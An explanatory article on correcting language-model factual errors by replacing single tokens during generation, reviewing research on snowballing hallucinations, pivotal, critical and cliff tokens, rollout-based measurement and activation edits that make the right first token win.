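# Replacing a single token during generation to correct a factual error

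## How one token can change the rest of an answer

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the text so far. One wrong token can therefore make the whole answer wrong, and replacing it can sometimes prevent this. *Monitoring Decoding* (Chang, Cao and Lin, 2025) gives an example in which a model's answer contained the false token "24", to which the model had assigned an extremely high probability. Replacing "24" with "It" and letting the model continue produced a true answer.

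The new token, "It", only kept the model from stating a number immediately. The model then generated the true statement in its later tokens, without anyone supplying the answer or looking it up. Whoever makes such a replacement doesn't need to know the answer, but the model must be able to produce it.

### Factual hallucination and how common it still is

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. A 2026 MIT thesis by Chuang divides hallucinations into two kinds. A contextual hallucination conflicts with text in the prompt, such as a document the model is summarising. A parametric or factual hallucination conflicts with facts about the world, because the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) encode the fact weakly or not at all. A model may also fail to use a fact that its parameters do encode, which fits the "24" case better than a missing fact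 does.

The strongest models still guess at facts. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol guessed on 55%, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), an article by the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Both ran at maximum reasoning effort on the firm's AA-Omniscience test, which lets a model decline a question instead of guessing. The 59% excludes questions the model answered correctly, so its share of false answers across all questions is lower. The best accuracy Artificial Analysis listed in September was 67%, from Claude Fable 5.1. A model with that accuracy that guessed on 59% of the remaining questions would answer about 19% of all questions falsely.

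The trend in hallucination rates is hard to read. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The October figure of 59% is not comparable with the 51%, because Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed questions that were public or had become too easy and added new ones. OpenAI's own figures are far lower. Fortune (2026) found that the launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and, later the same afternoon, 2%. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis are presumably measuring different things. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. The lowest in September was 1%, from a model with only a billion parameters, which can score that low only by declining nearly every question it cannot answer.

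These figures don't measure how many guesses are like "24", where a different token would have produced the fact. If the model lacks the fact, a new token can at most steer the answer towards an admission of ignorance.

### From a prefix to the next token

The prompt and all the tokens written so far make up the prefix. From the prefix the model computes a score $z_w$ for every token $w$ in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

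$$p(w \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{e^{z_w/\tau}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting outside the model. At $\tau = 1$ the model's probabilities are unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely token, and a higher one spreads it more evenly across tokens.

A decoding method picks each token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 is chosen about three times in ten. Two common variants of sampling discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold.

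The chosen token joins the prefix and the model starts over. The probability of a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product with one factor per token:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The first token $y_1$ appears in the condition of every later factor, so changing it can change all of them.

Suppose someone asks a model how many moons Mars has. The true answer is two. With invented probabilities, the model's options might look like this:

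| First token | Its probability | Most probable continuation | Probability of that continuation | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Three" | 0.60 | "moons." | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| "It" | 0.30 | "has two moons." | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| "Two" | 0.10 | "moons." | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Greedy decoding writes "Three moons." If "It" replaces "Three", the most probable continuation becomes "has two moons.", at 0.80. The replacement works here because the model no longer has to generate "It" first, which had a probability of 0.30. With that factor included, the true sentence had a probability of only 0.24, less than half that of the false one, so even a perfect search for the most probable answer would return "Three moons."

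Sampling does not fix the error either. Suppose that after "It" the continuation "has three moons." has probability 0.15, and that answers opening with a number keep that number. The answer is then "three" in 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.15, or about 65%, of samples and "two" in 34%. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers the probability of "Three" at the first step from 0.60 to 0.47, but it is still the most likely token.

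How widely the model spreads its probability at a step has a standard measure, entropy:

$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w)$$

The first step in the example has an entropy of 1.30 bits, compared with a maximum of 1.58 bits when three tokens are equally likely. If the model had given "Three" a probability of 0.98 and the other two tokens 0.01 each, the entropy would be 0.16 bits, but the answer would still be false. Low entropy doesn't show that an answer is correct, because entropy measures only how the probability is spread across tokens. In the opening example, the model also gave a high probability to a wrong token, "24".

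The dependence on earlier tokens is easy to find in real models. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with the question of who is the British head of state. A model that first writes that the current year is 2021 then names Queen Elizabeth, while one that writes 2024 names King Charles. The earlier text almost completely determines the name, so high confidence in the name is weak evidence that the year was right.

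The decisive token can also come later in the response. Bigelow and colleagues sampled many continuations from each point in a GPT-3.5 response to a question from HotpotQA, a standard question-answering benchmark. The most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, where it switched abruptly to Mia Sara, which was wrong. The researchers also found decisive tokens at points that don't seem to state a fact, such as the choice between "that" and "who".

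### Snowballing

An early error does more damage when the model supports it with further false statements, ones it would otherwise not make. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named this pattern "snowballing" in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4, the leading models of the time, 1,500 yes-or-no questions, using greedy decoding. A third of the questions asked whether a number is prime, a third whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and a third whether a series of flights connects two cities.

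GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time and ChatGPT 98.40%, so the verdict was usually already in the prefix when the explanation was generated. Asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly said no and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9,685. When asked separately, it recognised that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. Across all three sets of questions, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false supporting claims when shown them in a fresh session, and ChatGPT rejected 67%.

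Zhang and colleagues trace the pattern to a mismatch between the question and the format of the answer. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, can do only a limited amount of computation per token. That is too little to test a large number for primality or follow a chain of flights, but the usual answer format puts the verdict in the first token. Training also teaches the model to continue a text coherently, and the coherent way to continue a wrong "No" is with a wrong explanation. This account fits arithmetic and route-finding well, but it explains less about a simple fact such as the number of moons, where a token like "It" gives the model hardly any extra computation. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) offers a looser explanation that also covers recall. It attributes snowballing to associations learned in training, which wrong text in the prefix strengthens, much as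 a mention of "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely.

The accuracy scores in the 2023 experiment, 40% for ChatGPT and 17% for GPT-4, need careful interpretation because every number in the test was prime and the correct answer to every senator and flight question was no. A model could score poorly just because it tended to give one answer. The check in a fresh session is better evidence because it compares the model's claims with its own judgement of them.

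Asking the models to think step by step, which postpones the verdict, cut the error rate to zero on the senator questions, 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. But the reasoning could itself contain a false step, and about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers included snowballed claims. Sampling at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 made little difference, though temperatures below 1 still favour the top token more strongly than the model's own probabilities do. The researchers argued that top-k and nucleus sampling could only make an immediate verdict more likely, because they narrow the choice of tokens. They considered beam search, which carries several probable sequences forward in parallel, more promising, but OpenAI's interface did not allow them to try it. For beam search to correct an error like the one in the Mars example, the false answer's later tokens would have to be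 improbable enough to outweigh its more probable first token.

Newer and larger models still have this problem. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how much likelier a claim is to be unsupported after an unsupported claim than after a supported one. Across Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, this ratio rose with size from 1.08 to 1.71. The title overstates the problem, though, because larger models made fewer errors in both situations. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 0.74 to 0.29 over the same range, and the ratios imply that the chance after an unsupported one also fell, from roughly 0.80 to 0.50. Some of the association between consecutive errors may come from difficult passages where errors cluster anyway, although Chakrabarti limited the comparison to answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims.

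In the same experiments, the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, jumps at the first unsupported claim and halves within a single token. Its disagreement with a stronger model takes three to five tokens to halve. The model soon writes fluently and confidently again, but it is now building on a false premise.

### Other places to intervene

Replacing a token changes the prefix but not the model's parameters or how the model turns a prefix into probabilities. Several other methods for reducing hallucination change something other than the prefix.

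Some methods change the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing the prefix. Inference-time intervention, for example, shifts them in a direction that researchers have linked to truthful statements. This changes how the model processes the prefix without changing the words in it.

Other methods reweight the probabilities before the decoding rule picks a token. DoLa, which Chuang presents in the thesis, contrasts the predictions of different layers of the network to amplify factual knowledge. Chakrabarti's method uses a second, stronger model and intervenes wherever the two models diverge by more than a threshold. It compares their log-probabilities for each candidate token, then lowers the weight of tokens whose gap is far from the average gap, while keeping that average fixed. This cut the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%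 across six models. After reweighting, the decoding rule still chooses among several tokens. Replacing a token is the extreme case, in which one token at one step gets a probability of 1.

Whole-response resampling generates several complete answers without changing the probabilities or the prefix, then selects or merges them, often by choosing the answer that agrees best with the others. This works when the model's errors vary from sample to sample, but fails when the model gives an error high probability. About five of eight answers to the Mars question would be "three", so choosing by agreement would favour the false answer. The token "24" posed the same problem because its probability was so high that it would appear in nearly every sample. Chang and colleagues therefore resample only the tokens that a larger model flags as doubtful, and keep the rest of the answer.

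## Measuring how much one token matters

Researchers measure a token's effect by having the model finish the answer many times from the prefix that ends just before the token, and many times from the prefix that ends with it. They call each continuation a rollout. The share of rollouts that reach the correct answer is the prefix's success probability. If this probability falls sharply when the token is added, the token made a correct answer less likely.

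In the Mars example, 34% of rollouts from the bare question end in "two". None do after "Three", 80% do after "It", and all do after "Two". Real answers have far too many possible continuations to calculate these figures exactly, so researchers estimate them by sampling.

### Deleting a token is not the same as replacing it

A model that resumes from just before a deleted token can pick the same token again. Let $\pi$ be the probability of that token and $q$ the success probability if the model has to pick a different one. The success probability before the token is then a weighted average:

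$$s_{\text{before}} = \pi\, s_{\text{after}} + (1-\pi)\, q$$

Rearranging gives the drop that rollouts measure:

$$s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{after}} = (1-\pi)\,(q - s_{\text{after}})$$

The last bracket is the gain from forcing a different token, and the measured drop is that gain multiplied by $1-\pi$. For "Three", $\pi$ is 0.60 and $q$ is 0.85, so a gain of 0.85 produces a measured drop of only 0.34.

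The gap between the two is widest when the false token had a high probability. Suppose again that "Three" had a probability of 0.98 and the other two tokens 0.01 each. Forbidding "Three" would raise the success probability from 0 to 0.90, but the measured drop would be 0.018, or about one success in 64 rollouts. The false token "24" was an error of this kind. Finding out how much such a token matters requires forbidding it, not only deleting it and resampling.

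*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) reports 64 continuations from fixed prefixes in two Qwen3 base models, on 20 moderately difficult mathematics problems per model. After a wrong answer, the models reached the correct one more often when they resumed at a high-entropy stretch than at a low-entropy one, where they tended to fail again.

### Sampling noise and cost

An estimate from $N$ rollouts has a standard error of $\sqrt{s(1-s)/N}$, where $s$ is the true success probability. With $N = 64$ and $s = 0.5$, that is about 0.06. Two sets of 64 rollouts from the same prefix will then differ by more than 10 percentage points about a quarter of the time, so a curve of estimated success probability along an answer is jagged even where the true probability is constant.

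Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, tested how much of the curves' jaggedness is real rather than sampling noise by taking 1,000 samples per token on two questions. The curves became smooth almost everywhere, but a few sharp changes remained. The noise shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, as statistical theory predicts, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

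Rollouts take a lot of compute because each one runs to the end of the answer. Testing every token of a $T$-token answer with $N$ rollouts each takes about $NT^2/2$ generated tokens, or 2.9 million for 300 tokens and 64 rollouts. Bigelow and colleagues reduce this by locating the sharp changes statistically and pooling samples from neighbouring positions between them. They estimate that this cuts the number of samples by about three quarters, although pooling didn't help at the largest changes. Testing only every sixteenth token also reduced the compute, but it missed the sharp changes, which are the ones that matter here.

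### Three methods from 2024

The approach goes back to three pieces of work from 2024. In the *Forking Paths* experiments, Bigelow and colleagues started from a greedy GPT-3.5 answer. At each position, they tried every top-ten token with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. They then used a statistical model to look for abrupt changes in the mix of final answers. The method tracks the answers the model gives, so it doesn't require knowing the correct one.

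The share of answers with at least one abrupt change varied by task, though each figure rests on only about 30 answers. It was 63% on a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), 32% on HotpotQA, 27% and 30% on two sets of mathematics problems, and zero on coin flips. In one MMLU physics question, the final answer was uncertain until GPT-3.5 began to write an acceleration. It wrote 9.8, the familiar value for gravity at the Earth's surface, although the equation it had just written gives 8.9, the correct answer. For the first digit, "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. Measuring each answer took about a million tokens, which cost about $2.

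The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of positions to test with a method called pivotal token search. The search estimates the success probability at both ends of an answer and stops if the two differ by less than a chosen threshold. Otherwise it splits the answer in two, estimates the success probability at the split, and repeats this on each half until it has narrowed every large change down to one token. For a 256-token answer with a single abrupt change, this takes about ten estimates instead of 257.

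This shortcut can miss pivotal tokens. If the success probability falls and then recovers within one segment, it is similar at both ends, so the search stops examining that segment. Abdin and colleagues say the search is guaranteed to find every pivotal token only if the success probability moves almost steadily in one direction. They also restricted the search to questions with a success probability between 0.2 and 0.8, because few tokens could change the outcome when the model nearly always or nearly never succeeds.

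Pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. In one example, the model could multiply an equation by its denominators one after the other or cross-multiply. Both methods are valid, but the model was more likely to finish correctly if it cross-multiplied. Pivotal tokens are also not simply improbable ones. GPT-4o's chance of solving one problem rose sharply when it sampled "negative", which had a probability of 0.31. The most likely token, "product", had a probability of 0.66, so greedy decoding would have chosen the worse token.

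### Critical tokens

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, looked for the critical token in wrong answers to mathematics problems. They defined it as the first token after which every rollout fails and the success probability stays below 5% for the rest of the answer. To find it, they ran 64 rollouts after every token in 100 wrong answers to GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 100 to MATH (competition problems), all written by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model. In the answer to one word problem, replacing the critical token "owed" with "paid" made a correct answer much more likely.

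In 65% of the GSM8K answers and 87% of the MATH answers, the critical token was not the error that human annotators had marked. In the MATH answers it came before the marked error 56 times and after it 31 times; in GSM8K the split was almost even. When the critical token comes first, correcting the marked error is too late, because the answer is already almost certain to fail. When it comes later, the model could still have recovered from the marked error.

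Lin and colleagues then returned to the position of the critical token, blocked that token and let the model continue. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 rose from zero to about 30%, and pass@64 rose to over 90%.

Part of this improvement comes from how the tokens were chosen. Every completed wrong answer ends with a success probability of zero, so nearly every one must contain a critical token. By definition, keeping that token gives a pass@k of zero. The prefix just before it must have had at least one successful rollout, or the critical token would have come earlier. Almost any replacement therefore looks good compared with the critical token.

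The pass@64 figure of over 90% is also compatible with a low chance of success on each attempt. A prefix with a success probability of only 5% has a pass@64 of $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or 96%. A user would benefit only if they could recognise the correct answer among the 64 without already knowing it. Some successes are also luck. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found correct answers whose success probability stayed near zero until the very end and then jumped, almost always because the model had guessed. This pattern appeared in 20% of the correct answers that the small Qwen2.5-1.5B gave to problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

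The 30% is a better guide, but it needs a comparison with random tokens. Cutting a wrong answer anywhere before the mistake lets the model try again, and some of those retries will succeed. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) makes this comparison by replacing critical tokens, located with a paraphrasing method, and separately replacing random ones. Replacing the critical tokens raised accuracy significantly more, so the gain depends on the position and not only on trying again.

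### Cliff tokens

By the time an answer reaches its critical token, its success probability may have been low for a while. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for the token that starts the decline. They define a cliff token as one at which success probability falls by more than noise would explain, whether or not it reaches zero:

$$s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{after}} > 0.1 + 1.645 \cdot \text{SE}$$

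$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{before}}(1-s_{\text{before}})}{N} + \frac{s_{\text{after}}(1-s_{\text{after}})}{N}}$$

The constant 0.1 excludes drops too small to matter. The factor 1.645 comes from a one-sided statistical test at the 95% level.

In one answer by Qwen3-4B, the success probability fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at a single token. With 64 rollouts on each side, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.2139/64 + 0.2244/64}$, or about 0.083, so the threshold is 0.1 + 1.645 × 0.083, or about 0.236. The drop of 0.35 exceeds this threshold, so the token counts as a cliff. A later drop in the same answer, from 0.44 to 0.16, also exceeds its threshold of 0.227.

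Ko and colleagues applied this test to seven models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. They used 100 problems from GSM1K (grade-school word problems), 100 from MATH500 (competition problems) and all 30 from AIME 2025. Each model answered each problem once, for a total of 1,610 answers. They ran 64 rollouts at every token, stopping early only once an answer looked hopeless. This took 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors, with about half an hour per GSM1K answer and seven and a half hours per AIME answer. They found 709 cliff tokens in 358 answers. For six of the seven models, wrong answers had more cliff tokens than correct ones.

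One experiment tested whether the cliffs cause failures by taking each wrong answer with a cliff and generating new rollouts from two prefixes, one ending just before the first cliff token and the other just after it. The model regenerates the rest of the answer in both cases, so the difference in pass@1 comes from that one token. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, pass@1 was 0.60 with the token deleted and 0.23 with it kept.

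With the token deleted, pass@64 reached 1.0 for every model and benchmark. The threshold makes this nearly inevitable, because a token counts as a cliff only if the estimated success probability before it was at least 0.18, and a prefix with that probability will almost never fail 64 times in a row.

Ko and colleagues sort cliff tokens into three types by how the model chose them. A deterministic cliff is the model's top choice, with a probability above 99%. An uncertain cliff is also the top choice, but at a position with higher entropy. A sampled-off cliff is a token drawn by chance when the model gave another token a higher probability. The table gives each type's share of a model's cliff tokens. It also gives pass@1 on wrong answers with the first cliff token deleted and with it kept. Some pass@1 figures are based on very few answers, only four each for the two larger Qwen3 models on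 GSM1K.

| Model | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off | GSM1K, deleted / kept | MATH500, deleted / kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 34.4% | 17.7% | 0.43 / 0.28 | 0.45 / 0.34 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.4% | 36.1% | 19.4% | 0.38 / 0.36 | 0.58 / 0.43 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.8% | 41.9% | 28.2% | 0.63 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 25.2% | 52.8% | 0.60 / 0.23 | 0.54 / 0.27 |
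| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8% | 25.3% | 54.7% | 0.59 / 0.32 | 0.47 / 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.0% | 28.8% | 62.2% | 0.52 / 0.20 | 0.43 / 0.23 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2% | 29.8% | 21.4% | 0.67 / 0.49 | 0.48 / 0.39 |

The clearest finding is about sampled-off cliffs. Tokens that were not the model's top choice make up only 3% to 5% of all tokens, but they are 6 to 17 times as common among cliffs. When Ko and colleagues replaced each of the 17 sampled-off cliffs from Qwen3-8B with the model's top choice, the success probability rose in 15 cases. Greedy decoding would have avoided these errors but kept every uncertain cliff.

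### Many of the cliffs are probably noise

The deterministic cliffs are hard to reconcile with the formula for the measured drop. If a token has a probability above 99%, deleting it and resampling can change the success probability by at most one percentage point, because the model will almost always write the same token again. In this experiment the true change should be exactly zero, because Ko and colleagues used nucleus sampling with thresholds between 0.80 and 0.95, and at those settings such a token is the only one the model can draw. The deterministic cliffs must therefore be sampling noise, unless the two sets of rollouts differed in some other way.

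The shares in the table imply about 207 deterministic cliffs, or 29% of the total. That many false alarms is plausible because the researchers tested so many tokens. At a success probability of 0.5, chance alone exceeds the threshold at about 0.3% of positions, so an answer that stayed near 0.5 for 300 tokens would produce nearly one false cliff. If false alarms are spread evenly over all tokens, some of the uncertain and sampled-off cliffs are false too, and false alarms make up around 40% of all cliffs.

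Other results in the paper fit this explanation. When Ko and colleagues compared success probabilities four tokens apart instead of one, they found only 41% of the cliffs. They attribute this to quick recoveries within the four tokens, but a chance drop would also vanish at the next estimate. Every cliff had an estimated drop of at least 0.18, but the average difference in the new rollouts was between 0.09 and 0.15 for Gemma and all three Qwen3 models on MATH500. The Llama models have the fewest deterministic cliffs and mostly the largest differences.

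This affects two of the paper's conclusions. Deterministic cliffs make up a larger share in larger models, which Ko and colleagues interpret as a shift from chance errors to systematic ones, but a larger share of false alarms would produce the same trend. The deterministic cliffs also can't be used to estimate how common confident errors like "24" are, because a test that deletes a token and resamples can't find them.

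The main result still holds, because the comparison of deleted and kept tokens used new rollouts that were not used to find the cliffs. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.23 to 0.50. A typical token has a much smaller effect. For example, if the success probability of a wrong answer falls from 0.6 to zero over 300 tokens, the average loss is 0.002 per token.

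### How many wrong answers this repairs

The pass@1 figures in the table cover only wrong answers that contain a cliff. Ko and colleagues also report averages over all wrong answers, counting those without a cliff as failures. By this measure, deleting the first cliff token and resampling once gives a correct answer 13% to 43% of the time on GSM1K, depending on the model, 12.5% to 31% on MATH500, and at most about 7% on AIME.

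Going back to the critical token works less well, with 5% to 15% on GSM1K and 5% to 10% on MATH500. It did worse than going back to the cliff in 18 of the 19 combinations of model and benchmark that allow a comparison. Cutting earlier helps because the critical token often comes after most of the decline. In these tests the model could pick the critical token again, whereas Lin and colleagues forbade it, which may partly explain why their figure was higher, at 30%.

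The low AIME figures reflect a lack of ability more than a failure to find the right token. Llama-3.2-1B's success probability stayed below 0.05 throughout its answers to all 30 AIME problems, so it never had a good chance of success that a single token could lose or restore. Replacing a token to correct a factual error is limited in the same way when the model doesn't know the fact.

Even these repair rates assume that someone has located the cliff, which takes thousands of rollouts marked against the correct answer. Abdin, Lin and Ko and their colleagues all did this in the laboratory and used the tokens they located to train models. It isn't feasible while a user is waiting, when there is no checked answer to mark the rollouts against.

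### Recovery without any intervention

A bad token does not always need replacing. Of the 358 answers with at least one cliff token, 116 (32.4%) still ended correctly. The share rose with model size within each family, from 23% for Llama-3.2-1B to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 28% for Qwen3-0.6B to 52% for Qwen3-8B. Some of these answers, particularly from the Qwen3 models, contained only false alarms, so they had nothing to recover from.

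Other answers visibly recovered. In the worked example, the success probability of Qwen3-4B's answer fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one cliff token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. The model then wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic, and the probability rose to 0.80. The arithmetic error was a miscalculated value of 443, which was not one of the two cliff tokens.

Bachmann and colleagues found similar recoveries in models trained to reason at length. They used 128 rollouts per prefix to track the probability of success through correct answers to AIME problems. The probability dropped sharply at some point in 41% of the correct answers from Qwen3-0.6B and 18% of those from Qwen3-32B. The share was also high for some models without such training, such as Llama-3.1-70B at 40%. Intervening at every sharp drop would therefore interrupt many answers that would have ended correctly.

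### Long reasoning and other subjects

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check thousands of rollouts against a known answer. Most of it concerns fairly short responses. Ko and colleagues ran Qwen3 with thinking mode off, and they leave open whether their findings hold for longer reasoning or other subjects.

There is some evidence that decisive tokens exist outside mathematics. Besides the HotpotQA and MMLU results from 2024, *Forking Fast* covers 100 MMLU questions with 200 samples per position. The sharp changes remained at that sample size, so they are not just noise. For the reasoning model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the researchers resampled after each sentence rather than each token.

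Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, studied another such model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. They used Gemini 3 Pro to judge each segment of its reasoning, with human checks. Over 85% of the points where valid reasoning turned invalid came in the first 30% of the text. They then resampled the failed answers from the last valid segment, and at least one continuation succeeded for only a little over 20% of them. This test is generous because it restarts before the error and counts one success among several attempts. Replacing a single token therefore probably would not have fixed most of these failures.

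The most direct test of individual tokens in long reasoning is *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (October 2026). Yang, Wang and colleagues used three reasoning models and mathematics problems that each model solved in two to six of eight attempts. In each answer, they picked one position where the model was especially uncertain, tried every next token with a probability of at least 1%, and ran 128 rollouts for each token.

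For Qwen3-1.7B, the measured success probabilities of the best and worst tokens at a position differed by an average of 7.3 percentage points. The true difference is smaller, because chance alone would produce a gap of about 10 points with five candidates, a typical number here, at a success probability of 0.5, and a smaller gap near 0 or 1. Simulations by Yang and colleagues confirm that the tokens differ by more than chance, but don't show by how much. Because the positions were chosen at random from uncertain ones, the test provides little evidence about rare decisive tokens. It does show that high entropy alone is a poor sign that a token matters.

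The model's own probabilities also barely predicted which token was better. When two candidates differed clearly in success probability, the model gave the better one a higher probability only about 51% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a probe, a small predictor that reads the model's internal activations, to choose among the candidates. On 100 new problems, letting the probe choose up to 64 tokens per answer raised accuracy from 50.2% to 54.5% (95% confidence interval for the gain: 0.6 to 8.3 points). Choosing at random among the same candidates raised accuracy by 1.6 points, so the probe's choices account for perhaps 2.7 points, spread over as many as 64 tokens.

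## How far one corrected token goes in factual answers

In the mathematics experiments, a model that resumed generating before a critical token could often still reason its way to the right answer. But a question such as who directed a film requires little reasoning. The model has to recall a name, which may be only two or three tokens long.

How much the first token matters depends on whether it is part of the answer. In a written-out solution, it only opens the reasoning. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), researchers forced the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B to start its solutions to GSM8K problems with each of its 20 most probable first tokens, and its accuracy hardly changed. By contrast, in *Reason to Rote* (2025), small models that had memorised wrong answers to addition problems completed the sums almost perfectly once researchers supplied the first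 token of the correct answer. But a model can calculate the later digits of a sum from the question, whereas a model given someone's first name still has to recall the surname.

### An edit that makes the right token win

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested how much the correct first token helps models recall facts. They gave each model 500 questions from PopQA, a benchmark of short questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. Their eight main models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, have 1 to 8 billion parameters and answered 14% to 28% of the questions correctly.

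Their central quantity is the selection margin, the score of the right answer's first token minus the score of its strongest rival:

$$M = z_a - z_b$$

Here $a$ is the right token and $b$ is the highest-scoring other token that contains a letter or digit. If the margin is positive, the right token scores highest among such tokens. At a temperature of 1, a margin of −3 makes the right token about one twentieth as probable as $b$.

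The score of the right token is itself a product:

$$z_a = \langle h, u_a \rangle \, \lVert W_a \rVert$$

The vector $h$ holds the model's final activations before it picks the token, $u_a$ is token $a$'s direction in activation space, and $\lVert W_a \rVert$ is a fixed number for each token. Ruscio and Thompson call the first factor the answer's support. Their edit shifts $h$ along $u_a$ until the support reaches its median across the model's own correct answers.

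Suppose the right token scores 12 and its rival 15. If the edit raises the right token to 17, the rival might also rise to 15.5, because the two tokens' directions overlap slightly. The right token would then lead by 1.5 instead of trailing by 3. A rival that started at 18 would still score higher than the right token.

The edit put the right token first in 83.0% to 92.2% of failures, depending on the model, counting as a failure any question where the right token did not already rank first. A random shift of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. Nearly all the remaining failures were cases like the rival at 18, which Ruscio and Thompson could identify by arithmetic before making the edit.

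Lowering the rival token's score instead, to the level typical of correct answers, recovered only 2.6% to 7.6% of failures. The right token's own score stays low, so other wrong tokens can still outscore it. This suggests that weakening one wrong token rarely leads the model to choose the right one, although banning the rival outright would be a stronger step. The wrong token also tended to have an advantage linked to word frequency, but removing the frequency-related part of the activations recovered only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, so that advantage doesn't fully explain the errors.

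### From the first token to the full answer

Ruscio and Thompson then applied the edit at the first step of generation and let the model generate the rest without further edits. The right first token appeared in 82.7% to 92.5% of failures, but the full answer was correct in only 30.5% to 38.0%.

This result applies directly to token replacement because the edit acts after the model's last layer and so affects later steps only through the token it selects. Whenever the edit succeeds, it has the same effect as deleting the wrong first token and writing the right one. Dividing the two rates for each model shows that at most 35% to 45% of the answers that began with the right token ended correctly.

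Making the edit requires knowing the correct answer, because the answer determines the direction of the shift. The edit therefore measures how much a perfectly chosen first token could help, but it can't be used on questions whose answers are unknown.

A few of the failures were correct answers. PopQA accepts several names for the same thing, but a model that starts with a different accepted name counts as a failure at the first token. The published counts imply that this applies to about 2% to 5% of failures.

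Ruscio and Thompson repeated the experiment on five Qwen3 base models. During the edit, they also applied a mask that blocks any first token without a letter or digit, such as a line break. The mask alone might have produced some of the correct answers, so as a control they ran it without the edit on the same failures.

| Model | Right first token, with edit | Full answer correct, with edit | Full answer correct, mask only |
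|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 46.8% | 20.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.2% | 22.1% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.3% | 34.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 29.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.4% | 37.1% | 5.0% |

The mask explains very little. The edit worked less often in the smaller models, but that depends on how much it raises the right token's probability, which isn't a problem when someone replaces the token by hand. The second column divided by the first is a more useful figure, and it stays between 39% and 46% across the models.

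These numbers come from a revised version of the paper. In the original, a programming error normalised the final activations twice, and the edit almost never seemed to work in Qwen2.5-3B. In the revision, the edit recovers the first token in 90.7% of that model's failures, although the prompts and the set of failures also changed. Ruscio and Thompson withdrew their earlier claim that models fall into two groups, one limited by weak answers and the other by strong competing answers.

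### Writing the right token in directly

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, which shares its main title with another paper, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) ran the test by writing the first token of the correct answer at the start of the response and letting the model continue with greedy decoding. They did not change any activations. They tested 16 instruction-tuned models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, using about 12,000 questions per model from the English benchmarks TriviaQA, NQ-Open and WebQuestions. They excluded one-token answers because the inserted token would be the whole answer.

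Inserting the correct first token fixed 40% to 49% of wrong answers in 13 of the models and 22% to 33% in the three weakest. It fixed 46% for Llama-3.1-8B. Ruscio and Thompson's results imply at most 45% for the base version of that model, though they used harder questions and scored answers differently. Larger models make fewer errors, but beyond the smallest models, size made little difference to the share fixed, which was 41% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 45% for Qwen2.5-72B.

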